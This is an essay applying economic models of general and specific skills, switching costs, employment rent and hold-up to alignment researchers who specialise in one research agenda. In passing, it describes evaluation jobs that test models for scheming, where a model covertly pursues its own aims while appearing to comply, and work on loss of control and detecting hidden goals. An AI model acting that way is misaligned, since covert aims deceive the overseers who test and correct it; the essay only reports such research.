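# Specialized skills and the cost of leaving an AI alignment research agenda

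## Skills, research agendas and the cost of leaving

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than any that exist now. It is part of the wider field of technical AI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, defines that field as technical efforts to keep future thinking machines from doing serious unintended harm.

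People in the field sort this work into research agendas, which are sustained lines of research with their own problems, methods and vocabulary. Several organizations may pursue the same agenda. The boundaries between agendas are blurry. According to the survey, an agenda may be held together by a shared method, a shared aim, or just a circle of collaborators around a leader. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that he had hesitated to say he had an agenda, because to him the word implied that he would do specific things for a long time and expected results.

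Someone who spends years on one alignment agenda develops skills that few people outside it need. If the employer stops the work, or new evidence counts against it, that person has more to lose than a colleague whose skills any software company would pay for. This is awkward for a young field, because the researchers who know an agenda best are often those who would lose the most if it ended.

### Three kinds of working day

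Modern AI systems run on neural networks, which pass numbers among many simple units called neurons. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from these internal workings. This is difficult partly because a single neuron rarely stands for a single idea. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Because concepts can share neurons in this way, a network can hold far more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this overlap superposition.

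An interpretability engineer mostly builds tools for studying the inside of models. *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, a job advertisement from Anthropic, the company that trains the Claude models, lists sample projects that include Garcon, a tool that lets researchers access a model's internals from a coding notebook. Another is a pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes of activations, the numbers that neurons produce as the model reads text. *What is it like doing AI safety work*, a set of interviews from around 2022 with ten researchers, gives a better picture of how the working day is spent. The ten are not a random sample, and none is described there as an interpretability engineer, but the daily pattern of experimental work is probably similar. Alex Turner spent about six hours of an experimental day coding, one reading and one or two in conversation. Ethan Perez liked to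 write something during the day, run it overnight and look at the result in the morning.

Evaluators measure what a model can do, or tends to do, usually without examining its internals. The work combines software engineering with test design. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. When METR advertised for engineers and scientists, it wanted people to invent tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability and to analyse how humans perform on the same tasks, for comparison with the models' scores. The job also included running the tasks on current models and trying different ways to get a model's best performance, since a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* describes testing AI companies' models before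 deployment, with a focus on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to comply. Anthropic, hiring for similar work inside a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), wanted someone to write scripts that generate many test questions.

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, decide and trust. A typical problem is how an AI system that rewrites itself could keep the same aims. Altair (2025) says in *Agent foundations* that he spends his time reading maths books, pacing while thinking hard, and trying to state and prove theorems. He runs no experiments and finds it hard to imagine one that would help, because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet. John Wentworth, another theorist, told interviewers that he spent days at a whiteboard explaining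 his maths to a colleague, David Lorell, who would ask for examples or ask why a step had failed. Wentworth guessed that this made him two to five times as productive.

These jobs differ in how soon a researcher can tell that an idea is bad. Perez can find out from an overnight run. Wentworth named being stuck on a problem for a long time among the worst parts of his work, and while he is stuck, no overnight run will show whether the approach is wrong or merely hard. Staff can't give up an agenda because of its results until it produces some.

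### General, specific and agenda-specific skills

General skills raise a person's output at many employers, while specific skills raise it mainly at one employer or in one kind of work. The economist Gary Becker built the standard theory on this distinction. Lazear (2009), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, instead treats every skill as general and assumes that firms need different mixes of skills.

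Agenda-specific skills are worth much more inside one research agenda than outside it, whoever the employer is. An interpretability engineer is likely to have these as well as general and employer-specific skills. She can write Python and run large jobs across many processors, which almost any technology company would value, and Anthropic looks for five to ten or more years of experience building software. Her fluency with Garcon is worth most at the company that built it. Her practice in separating superposed concepts is agenda-specific because it is useful to any interpretability team but probably to few others. An agent-foundations researcher could use her ability to prove theorems in any mathematics department, but not her command of definitions that only a small circle of people use.

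### Two kinds of exit

Agenda-specific skills are tied to a line of work rather than an employer, so leaving an organization and leaving an agenda have different costs. The table compares the four combinations of staying and leaving for one interpretability engineer.

| | Keeps the agenda | Leaves the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the organization** | Goes on building tools for the same interpretability team | Moves to the same company's evaluation team |
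| **Leaves the organization** | Joins an interpretability team at another laboratory | Becomes a software engineer at a payments company |

She loses her employer-specific knowledge when she moves down a row and her agenda-specific knowledge when she moves across. She loses both only at the payments company, where she is left with just her general skills.

Some people leave an organization and keep working on the same agenda. Members of Anthropic's interpretability team had worked on "circuits", small networks of connected neurons that carry out a computation, before they joined the company. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski reported going back to his research without new funding after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closed its agent-foundations team.

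Leaving an agenda while staying in the field is harder to define, because agendas overlap. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the website of the Arb survey, lists "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers stop trying to reverse-engineer a whole model and use lighter tools on immediate problems such as detecting hidden goals. Researchers who make that move change their aim but keep most of their skills. Turner made a larger change, from whiteboard theory to coding, experiment design and mentoring. How much a researcher gives up depends on how much of their old skill the new work uses, which is hard to judge from the agenda's name.

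### Why a switching cost counts and a sunk cost does not

A switching cost is what a person would lose by changing direction, such as output, retraining time and reputation. A sunk cost is time or money already spent that can't be recovered. The two are easy to confuse because both come up when someone says "I have put years into this".

A hypothetical mathematician has spent four years learning the methods of one agenda and is planning her next five. If she stays, she will produce 10 units of useful research a year, or 50 in total. On a rival agenda she would produce 12 a year, but only after a year of retraining in which she produced nothing, so her total would be 48. She should stay, and the switching cost of a lost year is a good reason to do so.

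That calculation doesn't include the four years she has already spent, and the answer would be the same if she had taken one year or ten to reach the same level. Now suppose that retraining takes only six months. Moving gives four and a half years at 12, or 54, so she should go. If she stays because she can't bear to throw away four years of study, she is counting a sunk cost.

Her training still matters because it lets her produce 10 units a year instead of 3, but what she put into it no longer matters. A switching cost also doesn't justify staying whatever happens. If the agenda disappoints and an honest estimate of her yearly output drops from 10 to 8, staying gives her 40 units, and switching is worth even the full year of retraining. However, she makes the estimate herself and may have reasons to keep it high.

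### The stake in the agenda

Those reasons have a size, at least in principle. An outside option is the best position a person could take if they left the present one, counting both pay and the value they place on the work. A researcher's stake in the agenda is what they would lose if the agenda ended: the value of the present position minus the outside option. For a researcher who values her present position at $400,000 a year and her best alternative at $310,000, it is

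$400,000 − $310,000 = $90,000 a year.

The idea adapts the economic concept of employment rent. CORE Econ's *The firm and its employees*, a chapter of an open textbook, defines this as the value of a job minus the value of the next best alternative, which for most workers includes a period of unemployment while they search for other work. In the chapter's example, a worker named Maria has a job worth $10 an hour to her after allowing for the effort. If she loses it, she expects 44 weeks without work and then a slightly worse job. Averaged over three years, that alternative is worth $8.15 an hour, so her rent is $1.85 an hour. A researcher between grants faces a similar gap in paid work.

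The stake differs from an employment rent in the outside option used to measure it. An interpretability engineer who loses her job can look for another interpretability team, but if the whole agenda ends, those jobs disappear too. Her outside option is then the best position she can get outside the agenda, which may be with the same employer.

A highly paid worker may still lose little by leaving a job. CORE Econ contrasts a well-paid accountant, who has a small rent because he or she could earn about the same elsewhere, with a worker who earns a high salary because the firm's customers know and trust her. She has a large rent because another firm would pay her less, at least at first. Anthropic advertised its interpretability post at a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000. How much of that an engineer would lose by leaving depends on what they could earn outside interpretability, and most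 of the skills in the advertisement are general.

Pay is also only part of the stake. Suppose that the $400,000 above consists of $320,000 in salary and $80,000 that the researcher would give up in pay to keep doing this work, and that the alternative offers $290,000 in salary and work she values at $20,000. Her stake is then $90,000, of which $30,000 is money and $60,000 is attachment to the work. That attachment can take different forms. Justin Shovelain, who runs a strategy organization, named the sense of having done some good in the world among the best parts of his job. Turner's favourite moment was seeing how to prove something. Shovelain's satisfaction depends on believing that the work helps, while a researcher could enjoy a proof just as much on an agenda that was failing.

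### Interest or belief

Staff with a larger stake in an agenda may defend it beyond its merits because of that stake, or they may simply believe in it more. Observing who defends which agenda can't show which explanation is right. A researcher who thinks an agenda is important values her position more, which enlarges her stake even if all her skills are general. In many careers belief also comes first, since people who are convinced of an agenda are the most likely to put years into its methods. A survey finding that the most specialized staff were the most loyal would therefore fit both explanations equally well.

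A better test would be to see whether support for the agenda changes when researchers' job prospects elsewhere change for reasons unrelated to its merits. AI may soon cause something close to this in mathematics. According to *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, AI tools can now write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. A participant in the forum discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubted that most mathematicians would lose their jobs but thought that some might. If jobs for mathematicians became scarce, an agent-foundations researcher would have more to lose by leaving, even though the agenda's theorems were no more useful than before. If support for the agenda then hardened, self-interest would be the more likely cause. The test would be imperfect because the same tools might also speed up the agenda's own proofs, which would be a fair reason to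 think better of it.

The phrase "beyond its merits" is hard to apply because informed people disagree about what the merits are. In a comment on Altair's 2025 post, a critic argued that approaches without experiments almost always fail, and that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything. Another reader replied that Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's ideas about simultaneity all grew out of this kind of thinking. The critic, a self-described outsider who doesn't work on AI safety, has no stake in agent foundations and no training in it, whereas Altair has both. Discounting insiders' testimony because of their stake also means discounting most of the people who understand the work.

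Little of the available evidence directly concerns alignment researchers. It consists of a few hiring interviews, job advertisements and first-person accounts by people whose agendas ended, and these accounts come only from people who chose to publish them. Wage records cover many workers who changed employer or occupation and measure lost pay well, but mostly for ordinary jobs, and they don't include what the workers believed. The publication and grant records of scientists who changed subject are more comparable, as are the careers of physicists after the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993. Pay studies try to estimate the monetary value of attachment to a mission, but again mostly in other occupations.

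## Economic models of general and specific skills

An employer that trains a worker risks losing her to a competitor that didn't pay for the training. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, trace this worry to the economist A. C. Pigou, who argued in 1912 that firms would therefore train too little. Gary Becker's theory of general and specific skills was partly an answer to Pigou. It explains who pays for training and who loses when a worker and an employer separate.

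### Who pays for general training

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, starts from a competitive labour market, where many firms bid for the same workers and so pay them what they produce. Suppose that one firm teaches a worker something equally useful everywhere. Her output rises by the same amount at every firm, and rivals will offer her a wage equal to the new output. Her employer has to match that or lose her, so it earns nothing on the training and won't pay for it. She will, because the higher wage goes to her. She pays by accepting a low wage while she learns. In Becker's notation,

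W₀ = MP₀′ − C,

where W₀ is her wage during training, MP₀′ is what she could have produced had she simply worked, and C is the full cost of training, including the output she gives up. His examples are a machinist trained in the army, whose skills steel and aircraft firms can also use, and a doctor who interns at one hospital and can then work at another.

In an invented example, an untrained worker produces $100,000 a year at any firm. A year's training costs $30,000 and raises her output by $10,000 in each of the next three years, so, ignoring interest, it just pays for itself. If the training is general, she earns $70,000 while she learns and $110,000 a year afterwards. Any other firm would also pay her $110,000, so she loses nothing by leaving. Her employer loses nothing either, because it can hire someone already trained at the same wage.

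### Why both sides share the cost of specific training

Now suppose that the same training is useful only at the firm that provides it. She still produces $110,000 there, but other firms would pay her only $100,000, the same as before the training. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1994) considers what happens if either side pays the whole cost. If the firm pays and then offers her only the outside wage, she has no reason to stay, and the firm loses its investment when she quits. If she pays and then collects the whole gain, the firm has no particular reason to keep her, and she loses her investment if it lays her off.

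The firm can reduce the risk of losing her by paying more than she could earn elsewhere. More people then want the training than the firm needs, so it asks trainees to pay part of the cost. In Becker's model, the firm and the worker therefore share both the cost and the return. If the firm collects a fraction *a* of the return, the worker pays a fraction 1 − *a* of the cost C, and her training wage is MP₀′ − (1 − *a*)C. The table uses the invented figures and an equal split.

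| | Before training | During the training year | Each of the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General training: wage** | $100,000 | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| **General training: outside wage** | $100,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| **Specific training: wage** | $100,000 | $85,000 | $105,000 |
| **Specific training: outside wage** | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

After specific training, she and the firm would each lose $5,000 a year if she left. This is why Becker expects fewer resignations and layoffs among people with specific skills.

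Suppose that demand for the firm's product falls, while other firms do as well as before, and each trained worker now produces $106,000. The firm lets the generally trained worker go because her wage is $110,000. It keeps the specifically trained worker because her wage is $105,000, which is less than she produces. What the firm spent on her training doesn't affect the decision, and Becker remarks that "sunk costs are sunk". If the firm expects demand to recover, it may keep her even when she produces less than her wage, because she might take another job and it would then have to train a replacement.

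The equal split was assumed only for convenience. *Lecture Note* (Autor, 2003), written for economics students at MIT, shows how a firm might choose the wage. The firm's expected gain is the chance that the worker stays multiplied by the gap between her output and her wage. Suppose she produces $110,000 and will get an outside offer that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $100,000 and $110,000. She almost certainly leaves if the firm pays her $100,000, and the firm gains nothing if it pays her $110,000 to stay. The firm's expected gain is greatest at $105,000, where she has an even chance of staying. A firm facing that much turnover would need a larger return than the one in the table before it trained anybody. Bargaining between the firm and the worker over how to divide the gain is a separate problem.

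### Employers that pay for general training

Firms sometimes pay for general training, contrary to Becker's prediction. Acemoglu and Pischke cite German apprenticeships, in which firms must follow a prescribed curriculum and apprentices sit an outside examination. A 1991 survey put the average cost of an apprentice at almost 30,000 Deutschmarks a year and the value of the apprentice's work at about 12,000, a net cost to the firm of nearly 18,000. Much of the cost was the time of part-time trainers, whom the firm might have employed anyway. But when Acemoglu and Pischke left those trainers out and doubled the value of the apprentices' work, the largest firms still had a net cost of about 7,500 a year per apprentice. American temporary-help agencies also taught typing and computer skills free of charge to people who had no obligation to work for them afterwards.

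The German evidence is open to dispute. Stevens's *Human Capital and Competition* (2013) cites later research by Mohrenweiser and Zwick, who found that apprentices in commercial and trade occupations accepted wages low enough for their employers to profit. Manufacturing firms did bear a net cost, but their apprentices learned more specific skills and more of them stayed on. Acemoglu and Pischke also accept that Becker describes some careers well, such as that of an economist who becomes an assistant professor at Harvard although other departments pay more.

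Acemoglu and Pischke argue that employers may pay for general training because real labour markets aren't fully competitive. Workers can't move freely, and outside employers don't bid wages all the way up to output. If training raises a worker's output by $10,000 but her outside wage by only $6,000, her employer can keep up to $4,000 and may find the training worth paying for. Other employers could use her new skills too, but they won't pay the full value of those skills. The abstract of *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* describes this as market frictions turning "technologically" general skills into "specific" ones.

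### Lazear's skill weights

Lazear reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Many studies of wages had found that years with one employer raised pay almost as much as years of work in general. Yet the usual examples of knowledge that only one firm can use are trivial, such as knowing where the restrooms are, which Lazear mentions in the 2003 working paper. He doubted that such knowledge could be worth as much as everything else a person learns at work.

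His alternative treated every skill as general but let employers differ in how much of each they need. His example was a small Silicon Valley firm that sold tax-planning software, whose managers needed to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many firms wanted each of these skills, but hardly any wanted all three in the same proportions. A manager who left would probably have to take a job that used only part of what he had learned.

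With two skills, a person's output at a given employer is

output = wA + (1 − w)B.

Here A is the person's engineering skill, B is their skill in theory, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the employer puts on engineering. The following figures are invented. A mathematician with A = 3 and B = 9 works for a theory group where w = 0.2. An interpretability engineer with A = 9 and B = 3 works for a team where w = 0.9. Both then move to an evaluation team where w = 0.8.

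| | Output in the old job | Output on the evaluation team | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematician** | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2 | 3.6, or 46% |
| **Interpretability engineer** | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4 | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8 | 0.6, or 7% |

The mathematician and the engineer are equally specialized, since each has one skill at 9 and the other at 3. The loss from moving is the difference between the two employers' weights multiplied by the difference between the person's two skills. Their losses therefore differ only because of the employers' weights, which go from 0.2 to 0.8 for the mathematician and from 0.9 to 0.8 for the engineer. If the engineer had to join the theory group instead, his output would halve, from 8.4 to 4.2. A colleague with 6 in both skills would produce 6 anywhere and lose nothing by moving, but would never match either specialist in the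 specialist's own job.

### How job security encourages narrow training

People choose at least some of what they learn, and in Lazear's model a worker decides how much of each skill to acquire before she knows whether she will stay with her employer. She should weight her present employer's needs by the chance that she stays, and the market's average needs by the chance that she leaves.

Suppose the mathematician is still training. Her group puts a weight of w = 0.2 on engineering skill and 0.8 on theory, while the average employer puts 0.7 on engineering and 0.3 on theory. If she is 90% sure of staying, an extra unit of engineering skill is worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25 to her and an extra unit of theory is worth 0.75, so she will study mostly theory. If her chance of staying is 50%, the two values are 0.45 and 0.55, and she will study nearly as much engineering as theory.

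The largest losses therefore fall on people who thought their jobs were safe. Lazear simulated a market in which each employer wanted only one of the two skills. When workers had a 30% chance of staying, the average loss from leaving was about 30% of the return to experience that they kept wherever they went. When they had a 90% chance of staying, it was about 90%. The losses were much smaller, at about 10% and 30%, when the weights employers put on the skills were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A worker who had always expected to leave would have trained for the wider market and might well gain by moving.

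Workers' skills also become more specialized over time. The longer Lazear's worker stays with an employer, the more confident she becomes of staying for another period, so she directs more of her later training towards that employer's needs. A researcher could become highly specialized in this way through a series of sensible decisions, without intending to make it hard for herself to move.

### Why the number of similar employers matters

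The example so far gives the mathematician only one outside offer, but in practice she might get several and take the best. Economists call a labour market thick when workers can easily find many offers, including some from employers with needs similar to their old employer's, and thin when they can't. Lazear represents a thicker market by letting the worker choose between two offers instead of one.

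Let the mathematician have three offers, each from either a theory group with w = 0.2 or an engineering team with w = 0.8. If even one comes from a theory group, she produces 7.8 as before. Otherwise she produces 4.2. When half of all offers come from theory groups, the chance that all three are engineering jobs is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Her expected output is then

0.875 × 7.8 + 0.125 × 4.2 = 7.35.

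| Share of offers from theory groups | Chance of at least one in three offers | Expected output from the best offer | Expected loss from 7.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 87.5% | 7.35 | 6% |
| One in ten | 27.1% | about 5.2 | 34% |
| None | 0% | 4.2 | 46% |

Her skills are the same in every row. More offers would also help her, as long as at least one theory group is still hiring. If one in ten offers comes from a theory group and she can collect ten, her chance of getting at least one theory offer rises to about 65% and her expected output to about 6.5.

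A thick market also makes it safer to specialize, because a specialist can expect to find a similar job. Workers in Lazear's model respond by training more narrowly, which by itself would increase their loss from moving, but overall they still lose less when they move. Someone with very narrow skills may therefore be quite free to leave an employer if enough other employers want those skills.

*The Skill-Weights Approach on Firm Specific Human Capital* (Backes-Gellner and Mure, 2005) tested a related prediction on 13,604 German employees. In a thin market, workers should be reluctant to pay for training in an unusual mix of skills because they may never use it again, so employers should have to pay for more of the training. Employers did pay for more training in regions and industries with fewer job openings per worker. This fits Lazear's account, but Backes-Gellner and Mure only counted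 how many times in two years an employee had received training at the employer's expense. They didn't measure what the training cost or how useful it would have been elsewhere.

Becker had already written that the value of training elsewhere depends on market conditions as well as on the training itself, and that nearly all training would be specific for an employer with almost no competitors. Lazear therefore slightly overstated the difference when he presented market thickness as something that set his theory apart from the traditional one. Autor describes specific skills as the case of a market with a single buyer, and also criticizes Lazear for stating several of his predictions loosely. Lazear added a way to calculate how much of the value of a particular person's skills would transfer to other jobs, given who else was hiring.

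### From employers to agendas

Becker divided skills according to whether one firm or many could use them, and by that test most agenda-specific skills are general. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of operating a printing machine, which is little use outside printing but counts as a general skill because there are many printing firms. If four organizations pursue an agenda, a researcher at one of them can take her methods to any of the other three. If three of the four close, those methods become specific to the one that remains, even though her skills haven't changed.

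Skill weights deal with this more naturally, but a researcher's stake in the agenda depends on the employers outside it. If the mathematician in the example could move only to engineering teams, she would lose 3.6 units. If a rival theory agenda with w = 0.3 were hiring, she could produce 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.2 there, and her loss would shrink to 0.6, the same as the engineer's. A new theory group with different aims could therefore make it easier for her to leave the agenda than a second group with the same aims would.

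Two skills are too few to describe this properly, because a rival theory group might want a different branch of mathematics, and a single score for theory would then make the move look easier than it is. Backes-Gellner and Mure note that every further skill a person acquires makes an exact match with another employer harder to find. The formula extends easily to more skills, with one weight for each, but someone then has to estimate every weight.

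Several groups may also stop hiring at about the same time if an agenda's results disappoint. A researcher who had counted on moving to another group working on that agenda would then find no openings when she had good reason to look for one. In Lazear's model, a worker's job offers don't depend on why she lost her last job, so the model probably understates the loss in a case like this.

Stevens adds a reason why a small market may stay small. In her model, people with specific skills rarely change jobs, so firms gain little by advertising for experienced staff. The shortage of openings makes transferable skills less worth learning. Workers with general skills change jobs more often, which gives firms a reason to create openings for them. Under some conditions the same economy could settle into either pattern, and workers and firms are together better off in the one where people change jobs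 more. Firms in her model create jobs for profit, which many research groups don't, but a field where few people change agenda could plausibly stay that way for much the same reason.

If an agenda needs a mixture of skills that only one group wants, a newcomer has little reason to spend her own savings learning them. Lazear expects the employer in such cases to pay for much of the training, even when each skill looks general on its own. A funder that pays for this training also has money at risk, and for Becker's reason it would be reluctant to lose the people it trained.

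### What the models leave out

Lazear writes as if employers could see what a person is able to do, which is unlikely when her main achievement is a set of proofs that few people can follow. Suppose that the evaluation team can't judge the mathematician's theoretical work and scores it at 5 instead of 9. It will expect her to produce 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 units and pay her accordingly, although she would actually produce 4.2. She is tied to her present group partly because her colleagues know how good she is. Stevens describes an earlier model by Acemoglu and Pischke in which able workers stay with their employers for this reason. Becker had similarly noted that firms know little about the abilities of new employees, and he counted what they spend on finding out as a specific investment, provided that other firms can't learn the result.

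Uncertainty can also produce the same behaviour as specific training, even when nobody has learned a new skill. Viscusi (1979), in *Specific Information, General Information, and Employment Matches under Uncertainty*, studied workers whose suitability for a job was unknown at the start. Worker and firm both revise their estimates after seeing the first results. If they start with a loosely held estimate of a 50% chance of success, one good result might raise it to 67% and one bad result lower it to 33%. They carry on after a success and part after a failure. The workers who remain are better paid and less likely to leave, just as they would be after specific training, but only because the poor matches have ended. Lazear accepts that his formula works equally well for skills a person had before taking the job. A long career on one agenda is therefore weak evidence that the agenda made the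 person specialized, since she may already have been a theorist when she joined a theory group.

These are also the losses at the moment of moving, and the mathematician can reduce hers by learning engineering. If she raised that skill from 3 to 6, she would produce 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6 on the evaluation team, most of what she produced before. Lazear expects the cost of a separation to be greatest at first and to fade with time.

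The most serious omission in explaining why researchers support an agenda is attachment to the work. Suppose the interpretability engineer, who loses only 0.6 units of output by moving, would give up another 3 units to keep doing interpretability. His total loss is then 3.6 units, the same as that of a mathematician who doesn't care what she works on, so the two would be equally reluctant to move.

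Lazear's reasoning also shows how belief in an agenda could produce narrow skills. A researcher convinced that the agenda matters will expect to stay with it, so she should train for it and little else.

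## Bargaining models of underinvestment and entrenchment

In Becker's account of specific training, the firm and the worker share the cost and the return in proportions both can rely on. But a researcher may spend two years learning an agenda's methods before she finds out what her employer will pay for them. By then her investment is sunk, and the employer can keep part of the return. Economists call it hold-up when one party can claim part of the return on an investment the other has already made, and people who expect hold-up invest less.

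Someone who decides how to spend an employer's money is tempted to put it into work that only she can do well, because that makes her expensive to replace or redirect. This entrenchment leaves an agenda with too much specialized skill, the opposite of the shortage that hold-up causes.

### How hold-up discourages learning

Suppose that a researcher chooses how much agenda-specific skill, k, to acquire. Learning it costs her k²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. The skill produces sk inside the agenda and nothing outside it. The joint gain to her and her employer is

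sk − k²/2.

An extra unit produces s and costs about k, so the joint gain is greatest at k = s. With s = 10, she learns 10 units, which produce 100 and cost 50, for a joint gain of 50.

Now suppose the two bargain over pay after she has learned the skill, and she keeps a share b of what it produces but still bears the whole cost. Her own gain is bsk − k²/2, which is greatest at k = bs. If b = 0.5, she stops at 5 units, which produce 50 and cost 12.5, and the joint gain falls to 37.5. Going on to 10 units would leave her with no gain, because her half of the 100 produced would equal the cost of 50.

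| Her share b | Skill she learns | Her gain | Employer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Acemoglu (2024) derives the case in the top row in his MIT lectures, *Investments in General and Specific Skills*. The firm makes one offer after the worker has had the chance to train, and offers only what she could earn elsewhere. She foresees this, so she acquires no skills. More bargaining power would encourage her to train, but the firm cares about its own profit and not the joint gain, so it never wants to give her all the bargaining power. In this example, the firm does best at b = 0.5.

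A contract that paid her for each unit of skill would solve the problem if a court could enforce it, but a court can't verify how skilled she is, even though she and her employer may both know. Casas-Arce (2004), in *Firm Provision of General Training and Specific Human Capital Acquisition*, adds that where technology changes quickly, people can't even describe in advance the skills they will need. A signing bonus would make her better off but wouldn't give her a reason to learn more, because she would keep it however little she learned.

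Employers can suffer hold-up too. Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, modelled shareholders who invest and a union that bargains over wages afterwards. Each investment effectively costs the shareholders more when the union is stronger, and beyond a critical level of power the union itself is worse off.

Her share also depends on who else wants the skill. If three other groups pursue the agenda and bid for her, she can collect nearly all of the value she produces, and hold-up mostly disappears. It remains a problem where only one organization pursues the agenda, or possibly where one funder sets the budgets of all the groups.

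Someone who believes in the agenda has another reason to learn. Suppose she values her employer's gains at 0.6 times her own, because the employer will spend them on work she cares about. An extra unit of skill is then worth 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8 to her, and she learns 8 units instead of 5. If she valued the employer's share as highly as her own, she would learn all 10. Hold-up may therefore deter learning less in alignment research than in a business where staff work mainly for pay.

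### Tenure, long contracts and shared costs

Promised tenure removes the risk of dismissal. If the researcher thought there was a 40% chance of losing her job before she could use the skill, an extra unit would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 to her, and she would learn 3 units. Tenure would bring both figures back up to 5, but not to 10, because she would still have to bargain over pay. Tenure also doesn't protect her agenda-specific skills if her employer can move her to another agenda.

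Some field evidence suggests that security matters, though it comes from farming. *Incomplete Contracts and Investment*, whose abstract is in the Land Portal library, compared plots that the same households in rural Pakistan farmed under different arrangements. Households invested less in improving leased plots, but among leased plots they invested more where their tenure was more secure. Because the comparison is within households, differences between rich and poor farmers can't explain these results.

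A long contract at a fixed wage protects the researcher from a pay cut but takes away her reason to learn, because her pay no longer depends on k. Such a contract works better when the employer does the investing. In *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (Kessler and Lülfesmann, 2002), a firm that has fixed the wage keeps all the extra output from training, so it trains the worker properly, provided she stays.

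The difficulty is keeping a researcher once she is trained. Suppose she will produce between 100 and 140 for her employer, depending on how the agenda goes, and could earn between 80 and 120 elsewhere. The employer is sure to keep her on only if the wage is at most 100, and she is sure to stay only if it is at least 120, so no fixed wage can guarantee both.

A penalty for leaving could correct the underinvestment. Kessler and Lülfesmann report that the German revenue service charged trainees about 25,000 Deutschmarks if they quit within five years of finishing its three-year programme. Such penalties are rare because courts dislike them and outsiders often can't tell whether a worker quit or the firm pushed her out. If she had to pay in either case, the firm could profit by dismissing her.

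These difficulties are worst when both sides have to invest. *Contracts, Hold-Up, and Labor Markets* (1997) recommends that one side make all the specific investments wherever possible. A researcher can't hand over the job of understanding an agenda, but her employer can pay for the time. If she bears a share q of the cost, she chooses

k = bs/q.

With b and q both at 0.5, she learns the efficient 10 units, and she and the employer each gain 25. Becker's cost sharing therefore solves the problem completely in this example, but only if the employer can see which skills it is paying for. A researcher who gets one paid study day a week might spend it on general programming, which raises her pay at any employer.

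Acemoglu describes a promotion scheme that gives workers a reason to learn skills that a contract can't specify. Suppose a skilled researcher produces 100 in a junior post and 130 in a senior one, an unskilled researcher produces 80 and 60, and the skill costs 10 to learn. The employer commits to paying 20 more for the senior post, whoever holds it. It will promote a skilled researcher, because it gains 30 in output for 20 in pay, but it won't promote an unskilled one. A researcher can therefore trust that learning the skill will earn her 20 more, which exceeds the 10 it costs. The scheme works only if the senior post uses the skill. If promotion means managing people, the employer may have no reason to promote her for knowing the agenda deeply.

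### Why general training can help

Kessler and Lülfesmann found that an employer can have reason to provide general and specific training together, even when neither makes the other more productive. In their model, the worker gets a fixed share of her total output unless she could earn more elsewhere, in which case the firm matches her outside wage, which equals the output of her general skills. The figures below are invented and assume a share of one half.

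| Output from general skills | Output from specific skills | Half of the total | Her wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

If her general skills are worth 60, her outside wage is more than half of the total. The employer can add 10 units of specific output and keep all 10, so hold-up no longer discourages it from investing. If her general skills are worth 30 and her specific skills 70, she earns more than she could elsewhere. Another 10 units of general output then raise her wage by only 5. The employer keeps the other 5, which gives it a reason to pay for general training that a firm in Becker's model would never finance.

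The result depends on how the two sides bargain. If the employee could work elsewhere at full pay during negotiations and then return, she would demand her full outside wage plus half of the specific output. The employer would keep 35 whether her general skills were worth 30 or 40, so it would gain nothing by improving them. Kessler and Lülfesmann argue that real bargaining doesn't follow this pattern exactly, citing experiments and a statistical study of British manufacturing.

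Their firm also chooses both kinds of training, whereas a researcher decides for herself how deeply to learn an agenda. Casas-Arce's model is closer to her situation, because the firm provides general training and the worker then decides how much specific skill to acquire. If the training raises s from 10 to 12 in the earlier example, she learns 6 units instead of 5, and the employer's half of what they produce rises from 25 to 36. General training has this effect only if general skills make specific skills more useful. That seems plausible for an interpretability engineer, because a better programmer can do more with a method for separating concepts in a network.

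The evidence on timing is mixed. Kessler and Lülfesmann cite a survey of evening MBA students at Berkeley, about 80% of whom had some or all of their tuition paid by an employer. Employers paid a larger share for longer-serving employees, as the model predicts. Casas-Arce cites research in which recent hires received more training. Neither finding isolates the effect of hold-up, because a company might also offer courses to attract good applicants.

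In an alignment group, general training also raises the researcher's outside option, which reduces her stake in the agenda. She may learn the agenda more willingly and find it easier to leave.

### Specific skills as a signal

Agenda-specific skills may also raise outside offers even when no outsider can use them, because they signal general ability. An investment firm has no need for a theorem about self-modifying agents, but it would like to hire someone who can prove one.

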